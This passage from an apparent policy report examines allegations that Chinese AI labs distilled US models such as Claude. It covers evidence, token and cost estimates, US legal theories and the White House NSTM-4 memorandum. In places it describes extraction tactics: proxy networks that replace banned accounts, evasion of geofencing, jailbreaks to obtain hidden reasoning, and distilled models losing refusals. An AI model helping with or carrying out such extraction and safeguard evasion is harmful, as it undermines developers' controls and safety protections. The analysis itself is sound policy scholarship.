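The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, three weeks after MiniMax released M2. The dates would fit M2.1, an updated version of M2 that MiniMax released in December.

Two entries on the list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled are odd. GPT-oss-20b is an open-weight model from OpenAI, so distilling it doesn't require a fraudulent account. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a Chinese laboratory would have gained very little from distilling it in 2025. One possible explanation is that the agencies had a list of every model that Moonshot's internal platform could reach, and described all of them as distilled.

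This suggests that nobody checked the public text carefully, though it doesn't prove the underlying intelligence wrong. The lack of checking is a problem because readers have to take so much of the document on trust.

### Were there bulk queries?

Organised extraction from US companies' models almost certainly took place. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which compete with one another and run separate systems, all reported it within the same month. A provider can see the prompts sent to its own service, which accounts send them and how often they repeat. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts are hard to mistake for ordinary customer use.

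The exact counts are less reliable. Toner notes that the 16 million interactions are those Anthropic "judged" to be distillation attempts. That judgement depends on software that separates suspicious traffic from normal traffic, which is hard because proxy networks deliberately mix the two. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and blended distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

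Some of the exchanges may also have had a purpose other than distillation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. Such use breaks Anthropic's rules, since the company does not sell access in China, but it is not necessarily distillation. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were of this kind. The published figures are just as likely to be too low. CNAS points out that they include only campaigns that companies detected and chose to disclose, and thinks the real volume is much larger.

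### Did these companies send them?

The accusations probably identify the right companies, at least for the four that Anthropic named. A stray internet address could mislead an investigator, but metadata is unlikely to match the public profiles of several senior Moonshot employees by coincidence. OpenAI's separate claim about DeepSeek employees supports the same conclusion. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the records, so outsiders have to rely on their competence and honesty.

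They are also relying on companies that have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accused, and it argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it has long supported. That interest is a reason for someone independent to examine the logs, though it does not make the attribution false.

The agencies' advisory could have provided a second look at the companies' claims, but it overlaps with what the companies had already published. The account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours appears in both. Other details probably came from elsewhere. Kratsios described a platform inside Moonshot, and SecureWorld reports that the agencies described how StepFun organised pools of employee accounts and how Chinese companies ran central systems for routing requests. A model provider would struggle to learn these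 things from its own logs, so the government may have had intercepted communications, an informant or leaked code, but it has not said which. The public case against StepFun rests mainly on the agencies' own statements.

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence writing, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and awareness means only that officials knew. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. CNAS goes a little further and calls the efforts "possibly coordinated", because three companies used similar methods. But the companies could have arrived at similar methods by buying access from the same resellers.

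The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

DeepSeek denied one version of the charge in 2025, when it told referees reviewing its R1 paper for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some text written by AI. The denial covers the original R1 but nothing DeepSeek did later.

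The Chinese government has been more outspoken. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the September accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had already responded to the accusation about K3 in July. In the introduction to its translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it all the time. The latter argument is hard to reconcile with the denial, and Beijing has developed it into a charge of double standards.

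### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

The number of exchanges means little without an estimate of how many tokens they contain. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, roughly estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 16 million exchanges would contain 160 to 400 billion tokens. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding tasks.

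That would be a small amount for pre-training, in which developers train a model on a huge body of general text, but a large amount for the fine-tuning that follows. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the exchanges would amount to only 1 to 3 percent of that. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller. Olmo 3's had 20 billion tokens, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that R1's had 6.4 billion, a figure CNAS uses for comparison.

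CNAS concludes that the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. The table shows the calculation for each of the three and for Alibaba.

| Company | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Tokens at 25,000 per exchange | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot AI | 34 billion | 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
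| MiniMax | 130 billion | 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Alibaba | 288 billion | 720 billion | 45 to 113 times |

CNAS's conclusion is too strong for Moonshot and wrong for DeepSeek. On most assumptions, DeepSeek's share would have filled less than half of R1's set. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. This is a problem for the public case, because both OpenAI and the agencies write more about DeepSeek than about any other company. DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI or through undetected accounts, but there is no public figure for that.

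Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models on the agencies' lists. At that price, 160 to 400 billion tokens would have cost $2.4 million to $6 million if all of them were output. At Fable 5's price of $50, which Gordon reports, the cost would have been $8 million to $20 million. The real cost was probably lower, since input tokens are cheaper than output tokens and SecureWorld notes that transfer stations resell access at a fraction of the official price. Leading training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CNAS, so even the high estimate is a small addition to a developer's budget.

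The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At Sonnet's price, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost at most about $56,000, or 1 percent of that figure. The figure does leave out a lot else, since DeepSeek's own report stated that it covered only the final training run and not the earlier research and experiments. The agencies may have been thinking of what it would cost to produce such data without an American model. That is a fair point and a much larger sum, but they give no estimate of it.

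### Did the answers train the models?

The evidence here is mostly indirect, because no provider can follow its answers after they leave its servers. The prompts Anthropic described are what a developer would write to produce training data, and it is hard to see another reason to collect millions of such answers. Anthropic also saw MiniMax collect data and then release a model.

Another clue is that some Chinese models answer "Claude" when users ask what they are. Lambert thinks this comes from training on Claude's reasoning (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). But the web now contains plenty of text by Claude, so a model could learn some of this by accident.

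Some evidence also comes from inside China. CNAS cites a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread, and a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Chinese papers openly describe imitating the reasoning of Western models. The experiments in those papers used models from 2023 and 2024. This evidence makes the general claim believable, but it does not show that particular answers were used to build a particular product.

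Kimi K3 is the only case where the government has named both a teacher model and a student model and where the dates allow the allegation to be tested. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to a notice that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable was therefore on sale for about eighteen days, in two separate periods, before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July.

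Lambert infers from that timeline that distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could nonetheless have collected enough data. Lambert estimates that a fine-tuning set needs about a million prompts with good answers. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, and at that rate Moonshot could have gathered a million before the suspension. They would have cost between $500,000 and $1.25 million at list price, which Moonshot could afford after raising $2 billion in May.

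Moonshot had much less time for training. Data from early June would have left it about five weeks, and data from July two weeks at most. That might be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but not for pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters or for all the refinements that follow, which take months. If the government is right that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data, the data could have improved K3 but could not have made it possible. Claude models that had been available for longer are more likely to have contributed to the earlier stages.

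Tests of K3 are consistent with either view. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers judged K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. That gap is weak evidence against copying, because Anthropic had built guardrails into Fable to keep users away from its cyber abilities, so Fable's answers would have been a poor source for them.

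### Is distillation the "core" of Chinese AI development?

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development, not a supplement to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The argument is weak. Scale and sophistication show that the companies wanted the data badly, but a company can spend heavily on something that contributes only modestly to its success.

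CNAS makes a stronger case. It argues that the Chinese developers are capable, well-funded companies in a very competitive market, and that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for them to put this much effort into something that wasn't worthwhile. China also has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may depend on American models to fill the gap. Both points are good reasons to think that distillation helps, but they are little evidence of how much, since buying $6 million worth of answers makes sense even if the gain is small.

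Researchers who build models tend to be more sceptical. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that a frontier model's answers are an excellent way to start teaching a new model to reason. But he denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress and doubts that losing them would do massive harm.

In his February essay for Interconnects, Lambert expected distillation to matter less because reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt problems itself and learn from its own successes and failures. Generating those attempts is most of the cost, and another company's model cannot do it for the model being trained.

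An American model can still grade the attempts, and CNAS thinks a capable grader is valuable on hard tasks such as converting a large program to another language. Lambert replies that grading with a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much and bring only a limited gain. He thinks distillation is most useful when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. He also reports that open projects have had trouble learning from the strongest models and often do better with a smaller teacher. Lù and Reddy found the opposite in their web experiment, so the best teacher probably depends on the task and the student.

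The companies' use of computing power also casts doubt on the agencies' claim. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. A company that mainly copied would have less need to experiment. Moonshot has also published some of its own engineering. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one change to how information passes between a model's layers gave the same performance with 20 percent less computing power for training. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has no doubt that Moonshot distilled Claude, and probably Fable. But he considers distillation "nothing close to the whole story" and attributes much of K3's strength to its size.

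SCSP addressed the question by comparing the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty tests. It estimates that the gap shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 was released, and then widened to 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that the narrowing does not prove copying was the cause, and that test scores cannot show how much of a model's ability came from Chinese engineering and how much from copying.

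The timing does not support the agencies' case. The gap narrowed mostly before late 2024, the earliest date they give for the campaigns, and it widened during 2025, when by their account the campaigns were spreading from one company to several. Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier than the agencies know, and without distillation they might have fallen further behind in 2025, but this chart is not evidence that distillation closed the gap.

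Comparing individual skills does not establish whether copying took place either. Chinese models do relatively well on programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles. CNAS observes that one would expect this pattern if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if companies with limited resources had concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

Measuring directly how much distillation improved a Chinese model would require training the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has tested publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks, which is useful but limited evidence about the effect on a frontier system.

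The central disagreement is over what would happen if American companies could cut off access completely. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, it should slow sharply and stay slow. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* instead predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for technology giants with large stores of their own data.

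## Whether copying a model through its answers is theft

American officials often call unauthorised distillation theft. Kratsios wrote in July 2026 of covert distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", as Johnson reports. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, used the phrase "theft via distillation", according to Just Security. The NSA, CISA and FBI write in their advisory that the Chinese companies gained unauthorised access and so violated the developers' terms of use. This is a narrower charge than theft, because violating terms of use is normally a breach of contract, which a company pursues in a civil suit.

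If distillation counted as trade-secret theft, the government could already act against it under the Economic Espionage Act and the law behind the sanctions in the Ding case. Otherwise, officials need another legal ground or a new law such as the one proposed in the Model Theft bill, which has its own definition of an extraction attack.

No court has settled the question. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, wrote in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Beck Reed Riden) that no published decision was directly on point. In June she told the New York Times that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that developers had suspended accounts but had never gone to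 court to enforce their terms. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have brought a lawsuit or a prosecution over distillation itself.

Lawyers base their arguments on rulings about scraped websites, insurance quotes and borrowed passwords. According to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026), the outcome of a case depends on how the copier got access to the model and what contract or statute limits that access.

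### Breach of the terms of use

A developer that sues for breach of contract must show that the customer agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The agreement is usually easy to prove. American courts enforce "clickwrap" terms, which customers click to accept, and Henderson and Lemley note that Anthropic requires this of anyone who opens a Claude account. The breach is often clear too. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions, according to Beck Reed Riden.

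It is much less certain that a court would enforce such a ban. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract binds only the people who made it, so it is not equivalent to a copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts follow that ruling.

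The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in violation of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its claim as an attempt to control copying through a contract. Henderson and Lemley think a developer suing a distiller would be in almost exactly the same position, because developers probably don't own their models' answers either.

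In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, rejected the social network X's claims against a company that had scraped public posts. He wrote that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. The ruling does not bind other judges, but Henderson and Lemley think all of its reasoning applies to AI companies' bans on training rival models. Alsup distinguished X's standard terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies, so an AI developer might have a stronger claim against a large business customer that had signed an individual agreement.

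Some terms of service are more likely to be enforced than others. A ban on using a model's answers to train rivals restricts what people do with text, which is the subject of copyright law. Anthropic also bars use of its service from China, a limit on access that it justifies on national security grounds. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more willing to enforce terms that serve a public purpose than terms that block competitors. By the same reasoning, a developer would have a stronger claim against a Chinese laboratory for using the service from a prohibited country than for training a model on the answers.

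Even an enforceable contract may not bind the laboratory. If the laboratory buys queries from a reseller, the reseller holds the accounts, and the laboratory may never have agreed to the developer's terms. The developer would then have to show that the laboratory directed the reseller or persuaded it to break its contract. The developer would also have to put a figure on its loss, although somebody usually paid for the queries.

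Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason developers have not sued. The developers trained their own models on scraped websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, so they may not want a precedent that makes such terms easier to enforce.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information. Prosecutors can bring charges under it and victims can sue, though a company that sues must generally show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

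For years many courts treated breaking a website's terms as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He had a valid login, and the Court held that using it for a forbidden purpose did not violate the act. A person violates this part of the act only by entering an area of the system that is off limits to them. A customer who openly buys access to Claude and trains a rival model on its answers is in much the same position as the sergeant.

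Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers the use of false accounts the more promising basis for legal action against mass distillation. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the appeals court in New York upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The comparison is imperfect because those defendants obtained records that the site would not have shown them under their own names, whereas a distiller mostly gets answers that any paying customer can buy.

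*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is a closer match. It also comes from the appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Power Ventures collected data from Facebook accounts with the account holders' permission. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures got around the blocks. The court held that Power Ventures had no authorisation after it received the letter.

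Anthropic describes similar behaviour by proxy networks, which replace each banned account with a new one. It also says, according to Fortune (2026), that the Chinese laboratories got around geofencing, which blocks users in particular countries. A laboratory could reply that Anthropic had banned the reseller, not the laboratory. That excuse became harder to believe after Anthropic publicly named the laboratories in February 2026, and a formal letter like Facebook's would weaken it further.

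### Trade-secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over the kinds of secret that the Economic Espionage Act protects. A developer must show that it had such a secret and that someone acquired it by improper means or used it without permission.

Using fake accounts is probably an improper means, because the statute's list of improper means includes misrepresentation. The statute excludes reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made, and a customer who buys access under their own name and studies the answers seems to be doing that. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the terms of use would make this misappropriation.

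Identifying the secret is harder. The model's answers are not secret, because anyone with an account can buy them, and the distiller never gets the weights, which are secret. Developers therefore need a broader theory. Tishler quotes one in which the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations", meaning everything the model has learned, which its owner chose to make available only through controlled access.

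The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court in Atlanta held that no single quote was a secret but that taking so many could still be improper, because no human could have collected them by hand. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations that the defendants had copied software code.

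Sokhansanj probably has the stronger argument. The insurance quotes came from a database, so anyone who collected enough of them had a copy of part of it, whereas a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. However, developers could cite Hinton and colleagues' view that a model's knowledge is a mapping from inputs to outputs. If that mapping is the secret, each answer is one entry in it, much as each quote was one entry in the database. A court that accepted this argument would give developers a property right in what their models can do, which is far broader than a right in a particular set of files.

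Obtaining a model's hidden reasoning could change the analysis, because developers try to keep the full chain of thought from customers. Sokhansanj agrees, but he wrote in July that there was no evidence of this happening. Two months later the agencies listed chain-of-thought extraction among the Chinese companies' tactics. This doesn't settle whether the companies obtained hidden reasoning, because the DeepSeek prompts that Anthropic described would have produced newly written reasoning instead. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit in which the plaintiff claimed trade-secret theft through jailbreaking (tricking a model past its restrictions), but the parties settled before a court reached the merits.

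If a court accepted the developers' theory, American companies could also be liable. Trade-secret law also covers people who use a secret when they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had taken it improperly. Tishler raises the case of a startup that builds its product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a rival. A startup that uses Kimi K3 might have trouble claiming it didn't know, because three federal agencies have publicly accused Moonshot.

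### Copyright

A developer would normally have no copyright claim against a distiller. Such a claim requires the developer to own a copyright and the distiller to have copied protected expression. Distillers do copy a model's answers word for word into their training data, but American law protects only works with a human author, so in most cases nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. If a person added enough creative work to hold a copyright, that person would normally be the customer. Several developers' terms also disclaim ownership of the output or assign any rights in it to the user.

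The code that runs a model probably has copyright protection, but a distiller never sees it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that even the weights qualify for it, since an automatic process sets their values. Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to be copyright infringement under existing law, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground".

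Developers would get little help from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office holds that getting past a model's guardrails does not count as breaking such a lock. Patents are also a poor fit, according to Sokhansanj, because distillation does not by itself copy a patented method.

### Wire fraud

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that someone used electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deliberately lying about something important. They do not need to identify a trade secret or show that anyone bypassed a technical barrier. Opening thousands of accounts under false names fits much of this description. A lie about being in China is important because Anthropic would have refused the sale.

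The Supreme Court made fraud cases against distillers easier in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that lying to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the liar does not intend to cause a financial loss. A distiller who paid full price could still be guilty. But prosecutors would have to show that the distiller obtained property. The *Kousisis* defendants obtained payments on painting contracts, while a distiller obtains answers, or the computing time that produces them. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court limited the wire fraud statute to traditional kinds of property, and it is uncertain whether a model's answers qualify. The case would be simpler if the distiller used stolen payment cards or free trial credits.

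Resellers may be better targets for prosecution than laboratories, since they run the false accounts themselves and prosecutors would not have to prove what the laboratory knew. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes the resellers' sales to China as illegal and argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue them.

### Five cases

People use the word "distillation" for very different conduct. The table shows how five cases would probably fare under current law.

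| Case | Terms of use | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Trade secrets | Copyright | Wire fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses thousands of false accounts | Breach by whoever holds the accounts | Plausible, especially after a ban | Possible, untested | Unlikely | Plausible |
| A paying customer trains a rival model | Breach, but courts may not enforce the ban | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely without a lie to get access |
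| A researcher distils a model for study | Possible breach, little or no loss | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| A developer trains on transcripts that others published | No contract | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Someone distils a model under an open licence | Only if the licence forbids it | No | No | Unlikely | No |

Most of the conduct that Anthropic reported belongs in the first row. Several legal grounds might apply to it, but they all concern how the copying company gained access to the model. If that company had collected the same answers through one account in its own name, most of the case against it would disappear, even though the resulting model would be identical.

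The American company xAI may be an example of the paying customer. Its owner, Elon Musk, admitted in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden. He did not mention using false accounts. He called it standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own, which suggests a defence that Tishler expects other companies to use. Checking a model against a rival's answers produces much the same traffic as collecting training data, so a developer cannot tell from its own servers which one a customer is doing.

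Researchers are in a weaker position than readers might infer from the table. A company would struggle to show that a typical academic distillation project, such as Lù and Reddy's web experiment, had caused it any loss. But the company can close a researcher's account without going to court, and Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms already discourage good-faith research.

Developers have little legal recourse against a company that trains on published transcripts, because the company has not agreed to any terms and the text is no longer secret. Such transcripts are common, since people post conversations with chatbots online and researchers share large collections of them. DeepSeek said the AI-written text in its training data came from web pages, which would put it in this group. Paying for transcripts is more legally doubtful, because a buyer who commissions them may be helping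 someone else to break a contract. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying third parties' conversations as a route that is still hard to block.

The advisory includes an example of distillation under an open licence, Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software, so the agencies' complaint of unauthorised access in violation of terms of use does not apply to this example. Meta has attached stricter conditions to its Llama models to restrain competitors, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that these are enforceable, partly because people often re-upload such models without the licence.

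### The double-standard argument

Many critics think the American complaint is hypocritical whatever the law says. Their argument has three premises:

1. American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission.
2. Distillation is common practice in the industry, including among American companies.
3. Anyone who learns from others without permission cannot fairly object when others learn from them in the same way.

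The critics conclude that the complaint is inconsistent. China's commerce ministry relies mainly on the second premise. Chen and Li report that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world and accused Washington of a "clear double standard".

Western critics more often start from the first premise. In *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a 2026 post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, Georgia Jenkins compares Anthropic to a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the same pier. Henderson and Lemley see an "uncomfortable asymmetry" in letting developers use the world's data freely while controlling what others do with their models' answers.

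The first premise is factually true. American developers collected much of their training text from the open internet without asking its authors. Anthropic also allegedly downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune.

American courts have not agreed on whether such training was unlawful. In June 2025 Alsup, the judge in the X Corp. case, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, ruled for Meta on similar facts but warned that such training would often be illegal. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's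 summaries of court cases to train a competing legal search tool.

These rulings also affect distillers, because if training on books is fair use, training on Claude's answers ought to be at least as defensible. Variant's *License to Distill* cites the ROSS ruling against distillers, since ROSS also trained a product to compete with its source. But Westlaw's owner held the copyright in the summaries its editors wrote. Developers usually have no copyright in a model's answers, so a distiller may never need a fair-use defence.

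The second premise combines distilling with permission, which is certainly common, and distilling a rival's model without permission, which may be common too. Sokhansanj reports Musk's testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", but Musk is one witness and has an interest in making his own company's conduct look normal. The commerce ministry's claim in July that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation is believable, but it proves less than the ministry suggests. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, so an American company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission.

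The third premise is the weakest. A person can break a rule and still be right that someone else has broken it. At most, the hypocrisy of American developers is a reason to judge both sides by the same standard. The accusation of hypocrisy also fits the companies better than the government, which did not train these models. It still partly applies to the administration, because President Trump argued in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learn from.

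Defenders of the American position say that distillation differs importantly from web scraping. Their most convincing argument is that the companies behind the campaigns hid their identities from a seller that would have refused them, whereas reading a public web page requires no deception. Alsup's ruling on Claude allowed the training but not the piracy, and the same rule can be applied to both sides. Under it, the Chinese laboratories should be held responsible for how they obtained the answers they used, just as Anthropic was for how it obtained its books. This justifies action against false accounts but gives no reason to object to customers who use their real names.

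The scale of the copying is a poor answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Sixteen million exchanges is a lot for one customer, but American developers scraped billions of web pages. Scale can matter legally, as the insurance-quote case shows, and it helps investigators tell a training campaign from ordinary use, but it does not make copying from Claude worse than copying from authors.

Breach of contract distinguishes many cases of model copying from web scraping. Anyone who opens a Claude account clicks to accept the terms, while most websites never asked a scraper to agree to anything. But developers have not always respected terms either, and Henderson and Lemley note that many companies are known to scrape YouTube despite its rules. The complaint is also weaker when the broken promise was a promise not to compete, because courts may decline to enforce it.

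Others point to safety, because a student model can pick up a teacher's skills without its refusals. This could be the most serious concern about distillation, but it has little to do with theft. The danger would be the same if the developer had given permission, or if a company had built an equally capable model from scratch without safeguards. It is also uncertain how much distillation adds to the danger. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, investigate whether distillation improves dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether people could get the same help from existing open-weight models.

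## The White House memorandum and the sharing of information

No court has decided whether distillation is illegal, and the government's first formal response did not depend on the answer. On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent the heads of executive departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". In it he mostly promised cooperation. The government would tell AI companies what it knew about the campaigns and make it easier for rival companies to share information with each other. The second promise has been harder to keep than the first because of competition law.

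### What the memorandum contains

ANI's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* quotes Kratsios as saying that the campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to hide who is querying the models, and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies. Anthropic had published its count of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the memorandum was based on separate intelligence.

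Kratsios conceded that distilled models fall short of the originals, but wrote that they let foreign companies sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to Asia Times. On this account, the main commercial harm is that customers may choose a cheaper copy that scores well on benchmarks. The September advisory went much further, claiming that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development.

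Kratsios also complained that distillers can strip out security protections and undo mechanisms meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The second complaint is political. It echoes the administration's campaign against what it considers bias in AI systems, and it would be hard to test.

In the memorandum, Kratsios defends ordinary distillation as a recognised way to make smaller models and objects only to unauthorised, large-scale extraction. Within a day of its release, on 24 April, DeepSeek published a paper describing how its V4 model learned from ten "teacher" models, Asia Times reports. By Kratsios's standard, this is objectionable only if DeepSeek used someone else's models without permission.

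### What a memorandum can do

NSTM-4 is a statement of policy. The White House science office advises the president, and its director cannot create a crime, fine a company, release the NSA's secrets or suspend competition law. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) records that NSTM-4 took effect immediately, but the memorandum's four commitments have no deadline and are not assigned to any agency.

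President Trump signed NSPM-11 six weeks later. It has more force inside the government because it gives orders to named officials, including the defence secretary and the director of the NSA, as Government Executive reports. But a president's memorandum cannot change a statute or stop a private company from suing.

The table sets the four commitments beside what the public could see of the results by early December 2026.

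| Commitment | What visibly followed |
|---|---|
| Share information with AI companies about the campaigns, including tactics and actors | NSPM-11's order to work with willing companies (June); the joint advisory (September) |
| Help companies coordinate against the campaigns | A bill from members of Congress (July), but apparently no guidance from the antitrust agencies |
| Develop best practices with industry | Advice on defences in the joint advisory |
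| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | A protest to Beijing (April); public accusations against Moonshot (July) and six companies (September) |

The US government first protested through diplomatic channels. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) describes a cable in which the State Department told American diplomats to raise the issue with their host governments and mentioned a formal complaint to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

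Uren thought the four commitments were reasonable and would make some difference, but he compared them to the measures that had failed to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property for 20 years. He was most disappointed that Kratsios had left out export controls on chips, and suspected the White House wanted to avoid a quarrel before Trump met President Xi Jinping in May. IAPS wanted specific penalties and a policy on chips. In China, an article from Fudan University described the memorandum and the American companies' cooperation as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease over Chinese open models.

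### Why one company cannot see a whole campaign

The case for sharing information is that each developer sees only the queries that reach its own servers, and these may be too few for it to act on. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek and Moonshot each queried models from four American developers.

Suppose 100,000 business customers each use the same three AI providers, and 100 of them are secretly collecting training data. Each provider has a test that flags 80% of these distillers and wrongly flags 4% of the other customers. The numbers are invented, but a rare offence and an imperfect test are realistic assumptions.

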